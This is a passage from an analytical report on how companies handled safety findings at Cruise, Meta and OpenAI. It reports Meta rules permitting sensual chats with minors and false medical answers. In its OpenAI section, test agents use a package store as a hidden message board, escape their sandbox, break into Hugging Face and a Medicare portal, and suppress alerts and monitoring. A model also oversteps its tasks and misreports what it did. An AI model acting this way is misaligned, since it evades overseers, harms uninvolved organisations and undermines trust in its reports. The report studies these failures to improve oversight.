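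The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the car's unsafe behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the second movement, so better communication might not have saved the permits. Cruise then stopped driverless operations in all its markets and recalled 950 driving systems. It offered to pay $75,000 to settle a case in which California's utilities commission accused it of withholding information and making misleading public comments. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and in December the company cut 24 per cent of its staff.

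The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations by late January 2024, Smart Cities Dive reported. The company ended up with much more news coverage than the additional round of stories McLear had wanted to avoid.

### How to check a public claim

Tesla and Cruise failed in different ways. Tesla had published the limits of its software, so the issue was whether its advertising matched them. At Cruise, people in legal, communications, government affairs and senior management knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, but none of them made sure the company disclosed it. Sending more test reports to marketing would probably not have helped either company.

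A useful check starts by comparing each factual claim with the evidence for it. At 12:16 a.m., someone could have asked a Cruise engineer how the company knew that its car had stayed where it stopped, and the truthful answer would have been that it did not know yet. Staff could still have told reporters about the Nissan and said they were examining what the Cruise car did after the impact.

The reviewer also has to consider the impression a claim gives, including through names, pictures, reposts and omissions. Cruise's short video was genuine, but it ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. A company could show an advertisement to 20 people who have never used the product and ask what they think the product can do. If six of them say they could read a book while the car drives, the company should change the advertisement, even if the manual is accurate.

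The table applies such a check to five claims, including one from the invented chatbot example.

| Claim | Evidence | More accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's system needs "no action" from the driver | Tesla's manual requires constant attention | The car steers and brakes, but you must watch the road and be ready to take over |
| Tesla's software drove a customer home for 50 minutes | one successful trip | The driver had to supervise the car throughout |
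| Cruise's car came to a complete stop (before 3:45 a.m.) | no one had reported checking its later movement | We are still examining what the car did after the impact |
| Cruise's car came to a complete stop (after 6:45 a.m.) | data and video showed that it moved again | The car stopped, then dragged the woman about 20 feet |
| The chatbot's safeguards work 98 per cent of the time | 99 per cent in short conversations, 85 per cent in long ones | The safeguards fail more often in long conversations |

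Someone must be responsible for the check and have the power to hold back a statement. Quinn Emanuel recommended a small team from government affairs, legal, communications, engineering and safety that reports to the chief executive and is overseen by the board. A small team makes sense, since more than 200 people passed through Cruise's war room without anyone taking charge. But according to interviewees, Vogt chose the camera angles for the press himself and said that nothing would go to reporters without his approval. So the team also needs a way to reach the board directly when it thinks the chief executive wants to publish something misleading.

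The company also needs a way to correct claims it has already made. It should record who received each claim and send new findings to the person in charge of the check as they arrive. Cruise gave the "complete stop" sentence to at least six news outlets after its leaders knew about the dragging. If it had kept a list of those outlets, one employee could have quickly sent them all a correction.

Regulators should receive the most important facts in writing, whether or not they ask. Cruise relied on a video, a working internet connection and an official asking the right question to convey them. A company can also tell a regulator too late, as OpenAI did with Australia in 2026. Whoever signs the report should speak to the person who made the finding, because a vague question on Slack can lead to a false answer of "no updates".

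Checking every post this way would be slow and usually unnecessary. Marketing staff could reuse approved wording for routine claims and ask for a new check only when they describe a new ability, use a customer's story or respond to an accident. The company would also have to repeat the check after a relevant test result or software update. Lawyers may worry that a frank statement will help someone sue the company, but they can describe what happened without admitting fault. At frontier developers, state bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk give lawyers another reason to insist on accuracy.

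A check like this works best against ignorance and carelessness. Cruise's senior leaders had the facts when they decided not to amend the company's statement, and they might have overruled a reviewer. If Cruise had required them to send the board the reviewer's objection and their reasons for rejecting it the same day, they would at least have had to defend the decision to people who were not handling the press coverage.

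## Meta's chatbot rules, approved by several departments

Several departments at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, approved written rules that let the company's chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed the rules on 14 August 2025.

### What the rules were for

The document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, ran to more than 200 pages. Meta's staff and contractors used it to build and train the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on its platforms. Trainers could look up whether a possible answer to a user's message was acceptable. Horwitz told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that an answer was acceptable if Meta would not adjust the model to prevent it, even if the answer was not a good one.

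According to the document setting out Meta's chatbot rules, the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. The Reuters report, carried by Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), does not give a date for the approval or describe what each department checked.

The table gives some of the limits the document set.

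| Subject | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | romantic or "sensual" conversation; praise of a child's looks | describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | other hate speech |
| Medicine | false information, such as a claim that doctors treat advanced colon cancer with crystals | definitive advice in words such as "I recommend" |
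| Public figures | a false story about a living person's health, if labelled untrue | nude images of a named singer |
| Violence | a picture of someone punching an elderly person | death or gore |

One of the answers that Meta's rules listed as acceptable was to an eight-year-old, although the minimum age for these products was 13. Children lie about their age, so a company has good reason to write rules for younger users, but those rules should have required the chatbot to end the conversation.

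The medical rule allowed a chatbot to describe a useless cancer treatment as normal but not to say "I recommend" it. That restriction may protect the company from a claim that it gave medical advice, but it does little to protect a patient who believes the answer.

The document also did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting. In March 2025, a chatbot persona called "Big sis Billie" told Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired by a stroke, that it was real and suggested they meet. He fell on his way to catch a train to the address it had given him, and died three days later. In The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Horwitz writes that the chat began with a warning that AI wrote the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the warning off the screen. Meta declined to comment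 on the death. Four months later, the same persona was still inviting a Reuters reporter on dates.

### What Meta removed

Reuters sent Meta questions in early August 2025. Before the article appeared, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and contrary to company policy, which he said already prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently.

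Meta did not change the rules on false information or on romantic role-play with adults, and it declined to provide the revised document.

Horwitz told Hendrix that Meta said its senior policy staff had never really intended to authorize the passages. That is possible in a document of this length. Shelby Knox of the campaign group ParentsTogether Action argued that such explicit rules are "not an oversight", according to Common Dreams. The passages contained sample answers and reasons for accepting them, which shows that someone wrote the passages deliberately, but not that the senior people who approved the document had read them.

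### What the filings say about senior management

More evidence emerged in January 2026 from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal emails and messages that his office obtained, most of them from early 2024, when Meta released its AI companions.

In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions portrayed as under 18. He did not think this was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block the product because it sexualized minors.

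Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, seems to have agreed with them on this point. An employee reported in February that Zuckerberg wanted to stop adults from using such companions for romance, and to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations.

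In March, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One said that colleagues had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that generative AI managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. The same messages mention work on romance chatbots for users under 18, which makes the passages in the standards less likely to have been a drafting error. Reuters also quotes an email from Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, who feared that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

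Two people who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz separately that in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded product managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on their account.

Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and argued that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. This is a fair reading of the February message, but it does not answer the claim about parental controls. The filing contains no messages from Zuckerberg, so the evidence about his views comes from what other people wrote.

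The week before the filing became public, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had a new version.

### The proceedings in New Mexico and elsewhere

New Mexico's case against Meta covers much more than chatbots. It accuses the company of misleading young users about the safety of Facebook and Instagram and of failing to protect them from sexual exploitation. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in total. Judge Bryan Biedscheid gives these figures in the state's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), where he also cites expert testimony that adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualized conversations.

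On 6 August, after a second trial, held without a jury, Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. That brought the total to $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) put at about $60 billion.

The judge also ordered Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized conversations with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using them to simulate or discuss sexualized interactions with a child. The order lasts five years (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*), but it applies only in that state and sets no deadline for introducing the measures (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta said it would appeal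 and that it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

The state had also asked for a court-appointed monitor who could receive confidential reports from Meta's employees (Fortune, 2026). The monitor might have heard from the safety staff who lost the argument over parental controls. Hay and colleagues do not list a monitor among the measures the judge ordered.

Later in August, Meta agreed to pay 47 other states up to $17.1 billion over claims that it had designed its platforms to be addictive to children. Meta denies wrongdoing. The deal ended a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026). WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the deal would give an independent auditor broad access to information and the right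 to speak to the attorneys general.

The settlement still needed a court's approval when the states announced it, and New Mexico, Texas and Florida had not joined, according to Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*. In November, a Florida appeals court let that state's own suit continue (Bolado, 2026, *Fla. Court Says Meta Can't Dodge Child Safety Suit*). A $25 billion penalty that another New Mexico judge imposed on Meta in October concerns Facebook users' privacy (Business Today, 2026, *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case*).

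None of this has produced a public account of how the departments approved the chatbot standards. New Mexico complained that Meta had not fully handed over its chatbot records, and Meta replied that the records were irrelevant, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. The documents that would explain the approval may still be private.

### Why the review did not stop the passages

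*Reviewers may have asked what was permissible instead of what was safe.* Some evidence for this is that the standards allowed the false cancer treatment "because there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". By that reasoning, an answer is acceptable unless a rule forbids it, however harmful it might be. The reviewers may have thought about children in the same way, but this is an inference.

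This approach may come from moderating what users post. A social media company has reason to leave up many posts it dislikes, because removing them limits what people can say to each other. The summary of the February 2024 meeting used similar language when it recorded that Zuckerberg wanted to emphasize choice and "non-censorship". But a chatbot's answer comes from Meta's own product. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters that producing troubling material is morally and technically different from letting a user post it.

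*Each department may have relied on another.* Suppose each of three departments has a 70 per cent chance of noticing a bad passage. If they all read it independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If two of them skip it because they assume the third has checked it, the chance is 30 per cent, even though all three have approved the document. The document has more than 200 pages, so a lawyer could easily have read the defamation sections closely and left the sections about children to someone else. There is no public evidence that this happened.

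*Management wanted a less cautious product.* The filings and Horwitz's two sources support this, though all of the evidence is second-hand. The link to the approval is an inference, because no published message shows that a reviewer accepted a passage to please Zuckerberg. Even without a request from him, a reviewer who knew that he found the chatbots boring could have expected to lose an argument for stricter rules. Since he reportedly objected only to "explicit" conversations with younger teenagers, the reviewer could also have believed that he would accept romantic ones.

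*Nobody with knowledge of children had a veto.* The messages about parental controls are the most direct evidence for this, because staff argued for a safeguard and lost. Sinha and Davis may also have reviewed the standards as members of the public policy staff. If so, people who knew about child safety took part but either missed the passages or could not stop them. Meta dissolved its Responsible AI division in late 2023, shortly before it released the companions. That may have left fewer specialists to object, although Meta could have moved them to other teams.

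These explanations are compatible, and the last two seem the most likely to have mattered. If managers want fewer restrictions and the specialists cannot insist on more, the other reviewers have little reason to use their influence to contest a few paragraphs.

### Whether involving more departments would have helped

Meta's lawyers, policy staff and ethicist approved the standards, which counts against the idea that a decision becomes safer when more departments take part.

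The extra approvals may even have done harm. A contractor disturbed by an example would have seen that the lawyers and the chief ethicist had accepted it, and might have decided it was not her place to object. This too is an inference, but the reaction would be natural.

The public rarely hears about the passages that reviewers remove, so one failure doesn't show that such reviews are useless. Meta's standards also forbade some dangerous answers, and the same lawyers and policy staff may have insisted on those limits.

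A defender of wider involvement can reply that Meta involved the wrong people or asked them the wrong question. Meta's quick correction supports this, since it removed the passages within two weeks of a reporter's questions, though it had learned nothing new about children in that time. People at the company could recognize the problem once they had to consider defending the rule in public. But the threat of bad publicity also gave Meta a stronger reason to remove the passages, so having to consider that question may not fully explain the removal.

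This reply can become too convenient, since after any failure someone can claim that the right person was missing. It is more useful if the company decides beforehand who the right person is. For rules about minors, it could require a child-safety specialist to approve each passage and to ask whether the chatbot's answer could harm a 13-year-old who took it seriously. If harmful passages still got through, that would be evidence against the reply.

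The specialist would also need protection from being overruled in private, which independent challenge and audit could help provide. Senator Markey's office had already urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, and Clegg, one of the company's most senior executives, thought its approach to sexualized companions was unwise, but neither had the power to block that approach.

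## Warnings, incidents and senior management at OpenAI in 2026

Meta's rules concerned chatbots intended for the public, but OpenAI's most serious incidents of 2026 happened while the company was still training and testing models on its own systems. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, running programs and using tools. Some escaped from their test environments and broke into other organizations' computers. Employees had warned executives about the testing months earlier.

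| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees warn that OpenAI monitors its tests poorly | the employees and the executives they emailed |
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | an internal team, at least in part |
| 18 June | A model reads non-public Medicare statistics in Australia | apparently nobody |
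| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to the agents' message board | on-call security staff |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system | incident responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face, then the public on 21 July |
| August | OpenAI discovers the Medicare access | OpenAI |
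| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian government | OpenAI and whoever read the email |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | the public |

### Warnings before the incidents

Two OpenAI employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to emails seen by the New York Times (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*). Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

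This warning reached executives who had the power to act on it, and they decided not to. Nobody has publicly identified them. According to the full article, republished by DT Next, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

Other employees had similar concerns. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, the sealed environments where it tests models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked for security problems, according to the Reuters article carried by NDTV. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

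Outsiders who reported flaws had trouble too. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation used OpenAI's official programme to report a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. The report made no progress until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI directly.

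OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for them and acted immediately on the flaws outsiders reported. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster".

The employees seem to have been right about the monitoring. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it had mainly monitored the reasoning of models its staff used for coding, and had focused less on models in research tests. It estimated that its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI built the system knowing what the agents had done.

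It is less certain that the executives' decision caused the break-in. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so OpenAI had no need to hurry its tests to meet a release date. The emails may have been about other models.

### The alarms in May, June and July

In May, agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages that many of them could use. By 26 May, some had used the store to reach the internet without permission. OpenAI's report says an internal team noticed some of this at about the same time, but doesn't name the team or say whom it told.

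On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They found that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

This mistake may have been easy to make, because in a test of hacking skill, an alarm about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working. The staff would have needed a rule for distinguishing attacks on the test's targets from attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and instructions for responding to attacks on OpenAI's systems at a weekend (27 June was a Saturday).

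Late on 4 July, the agents' activity made the package store unavailable. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, rebuilt it and fixed the flaws they had found. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

OpenAI says that during the repairs, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or why the agents' communication mattered. But the on-call staff had identified the board nine days before the repairs ended. Someone who knew only about the software flaw could reasonably think that fixing it had solved the problem, but knowing that the agents were sharing what they learned would have given that person more reason to expect another attempt, and perhaps to keep the tests switched off.

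Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, accepting that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Better monitoring, which the two employees had asked for, would therefore have solved only part of the problem. The alarm on 27 June worked, and the people who responded understood much of what was happening. But they either lacked the authority to stop the test or had no reason to think they should, and what they knew did not reach the leaders who had to judge the next alarm.

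### How OpenAI discovered the break-in

Hugging Face hosts models and data for other AI developers. The agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, expecting to find material that would help them complete their tests. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI to investigate. The responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them after the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI learned from this exchange, on 20 July, that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

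From then on, regular reports from teams across the company kept senior managers well informed, and OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. Even so, carrying out the decision to stop took time. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the models involved. They later found another copy still in use and shut it down on 29 July, so a chief executive who relied on the first report would have wrongly believed for six days that all the work had stopped.

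OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only what the agents had done between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore didn't cover the signs in May, the advice on 27 June or the repairs on 5 and 6 July. The public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of those earlier decisions, which matter most for establishing who knew what.

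OpenAI has since begun sending the most serious alerts to staff who are on call at all hours and can end an experiment themselves. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is an improvement on June, when the test continued unless someone found a reason to stop it.

OpenAI is working out which teams must take part in responding to an incident, and who decides whether to pause a test, inform the affected organizations or restart the test. It said the agents' behaviour had not fitted neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents. In September it introduced a new process for employees to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

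### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched old records for similar behaviour. In August it found that on 18 June an unreleased model had accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI said the model had been looking for answers during a test and had not obtained personal health records.

OpenAI informed the Australian government on 10 September, by email to a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. That was 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after the discovery, depending on its date in August. Hugging Face had heard from OpenAI within a day, although that was easier because the two companies were already in contact and both were investigating.

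Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public in late September. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, which Altman had declined to attend. Kwon apologized and admitted that the company's response "was not good enough".

Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him concluding that it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the government might never have discovered the access if OpenAI had not written.

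OpenAI could have privately told the agency's security staff that one of its models had reached non-public statistics on 18 June, that the company did not yet know how much the model had read, and that an engineer was available by phone. The agency could then have looked for the security hole while OpenAI continued its inquiry. The wish for more facts is understandable, since a false alarm about a national health system could frighten millions of people, but a private message to security staff need not frighten anyone.

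OpenAI has not said which departments handled the case, but several had work to do before a useful notice could go out:

- *Research and security* had to establish which site the model had reached, what it had read and whether other models could still get in.
- *Legal* had to check whether the company had a duty to report the access and what it could safely admit. Australia later considered whether the access had broken its laws.
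- *Government affairs* had to find the right official and make sure that person had received the message.
- *Communications* had to prepare an explanation for the day the news became public.
- *Senior management* had to set a deadline and decide what to do if the others were not ready.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these steps took so long. The use of a public address suggests that government affairs staff were not involved or had little influence, since finding the right contact is their job. Kwon seemed to recognize this when he told the inquiry that OpenAI now had to use "all the right channels" so that several parts of a government heard the news. He had said in connection with the Tumbler Ridge case that the legal department reported to him, so some of the people who could have sped up the notice probably worked for him.

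A company can avoid much of the delay by agreeing on the order of work in advance. It could let the head of security send a short first notice within, say, 72 hours of a discovery, with a copy to the lawyers, and leave the full explanation until later. A lawyer who wanted to hold the notice back would have to ask a named executive before the deadline. OpenAI needed such a routine, because by the day of the hearing it had informed more than 100 organizations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

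Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify those affected immediately in future. He also supported a legal duty to report such breaches, which the Australian government was considering. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). But Anthropic's agents have broken into other organizations' systems.

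OpenAI is also spending more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, to search tests back to November 2025 for past incidents. The executives who wanted tests to keep to the release schedule probably did not count this expense among the possible costs of poor monitoring.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model then because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

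The tests had found two main problems. Astra sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Reports of the decision did not name the evaluations or give the scores.

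Jain also said Astra was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that this improvement did not outweigh the failures. The prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in had also been trained to persist, so OpenAI had recently seen what an agent can do when it keeps trying and ignores its limits.

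Nobody has said publicly who made the decision. Researchers raised the problem and Jain explained the outcome, but under OpenAI's published procedure the chief executive or someone he chooses makes the final decision. It is also unknown whether finance, marketing or support staff gave a view. They must have had work to do afterwards, since the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

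The decision is good evidence that a test result can reach OpenAI's management and stop a launch. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a model that a few testers felt was "slightly off", because favourable figures on user behaviour outweighed their impression. This time the testers had figures showing that the new model was worse than one already on sale. OpenAI had also promised after the 2025 episode to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it appears to have kept that promise here.

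It is only one decision, though, and OpenAI made it under unusual pressure. Australia had just revealed the Medicare access, and OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after new safeguards failed to keep one of them off the internet. OpenAI could also wait more easily than if Astra had been its only new product. It had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before and promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

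Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but sets an "extremely high bar" when it releases them to users. This difference helps explain the rest of the year. A launch review could catch Astra because OpenAI wanted to sell it, but would never have examined the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI had no plans to release. For a model like that, the important decision is whether to start or continue a test, and in early July the people responsible for that decision did not have all the facts.

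### Robinson's resignation and California's lawsuit

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers two days earlier, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and his resignation.

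Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes his view that specific rules and new laws are not enough without a change of culture.

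Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that the former employee considered staying to argue for such a change, but thought it next to impossible because the company moved so fast.

OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The decision on Astra, less than a week earlier, supports this. However, both that decision and the September pause in training came after agents had attacked other organizations, which is the pattern Robinson described.

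His argument has weaknesses. Some faults appear only when many people use a product, so a developer that planned for years could still miss them. Engineers at nuclear plants and airports know fairly well how their equipment fails, after decades of accidents and near misses, and AI developers don't yet have that knowledge. But his argument is stronger for internal tests than for releases. A company can learn by trial and error when a chatbot gives a bad answer and a user complains, but that approach is harder to defend when the error is a break-in at another company that never agreed to take part.

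On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it kept its tests under strict control. He is asking the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the conduct.

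Bonta counts 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number depends partly on how thoroughly OpenAI searched its records, so a developer that searched less would have fewer incidents to report. OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the claims by early December.

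The complaint also raises a problem with OpenAI's new alarms. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted that in October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A rule that staff must respond within 30 minutes does not help if an agent has suppressed the alert. METR, one of the company's outside assessors, is due to examine OpenAI's monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

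If the case goes to trial, the state may obtain the employees' emails and the executives' answers. These could show whether anyone in management had a reason besides the schedule for leaving the monitoring unchanged.

### How widely to share a sensitive finding

These events seem to support telling more people about safety findings, but OpenAI also had trouble because too many people could see its secrets. In November, Reuters reported that the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-sharing site GitHub.

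OpenAI answered that it keeps its most sensitive work separate under strict controls, and that the repository does not contain the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

Intruders have used this kind of access. In 2023, an outsider got into OpenAI's company-wide Slack channels and took details about its GPT-4 model. In 2026, Hacktron's researchers reached the code repository through employees' accounts. The engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an OpenAI conference room had allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. In late October, a security start-up said it had broken into Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models.

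The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people can open a document. Suppose each person has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a year, either deliberately or because someone steals their password. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 0.2 per cent with 20 readers and about 39 per cent with 5,000.

Although employees could read thousands of pages about other people's projects, the OpenAI leaders responsible for incidents did not know that agents were exchanging messages. People find something in a repository only if they have a reason to look for it, so the leaders needed someone to send them a short message about the board on 27 June.

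A company can therefore restrict the details of a finding and still make sure the right people know about it. The table applies this to three of OpenAI's findings.

| Finding | Who needed it promptly | What they needed to know | What could stay restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents shared messages and reached the internet | leaders who decide whether tests continue | which test, since when, and whether it was still happening | how the agents got out |
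| A model read Medicare statistics | legal, government affairs, communications and senior management | the site, the date, the kind of data and the open questions | the model's design; the way in, except for the agency's security staff |
| GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions | whoever approves the launch | the full test results | the test questions |
| The same finding | finance, marketing and support | that there would be no launch in October, and the reason in a sentence | the detailed results |

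Restricting details also has drawbacks. Researchers value open discussion, partly because the field grew out of universities, and someone from another team may spot a danger that the people closest to a project have missed. A manager can use secrecy to hide an unwelcome result. Staff may also become too cautious, especially after OpenAI's October dismissals.

Security also takes time. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that competition is now so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, managers may put off the access controls and the briefings.

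A register of safety findings that all employees can see could limit these drawbacks. Each entry would give a one-line description, the date and the name of the person responsible, and anyone who needed the details could ask that person. The company would record each request and refusal, so that an auditor or a director could see who had asked for details and whether they got them. The company would have to delay some entries, for instance until another organization had fixed a flaw that the entry would reveal. Even the entry "agents in a hacking test are using an internal system to communicate" would have given OpenAI's leaders more information in the first week of July than they apparently had.

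## What studies of practitioners find across companies

The cases at OpenAI, Tesla, Cruise and Meta became public because something went wrong, so they may make companies' normal practices look worse than they are. Researchers have also interviewed and surveyed people who build AI systems about ordinary projects, most of which never made the news. Deng and colleagues' August 2026 review covers 161 of these studies.

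### How the reviewers chose the studies

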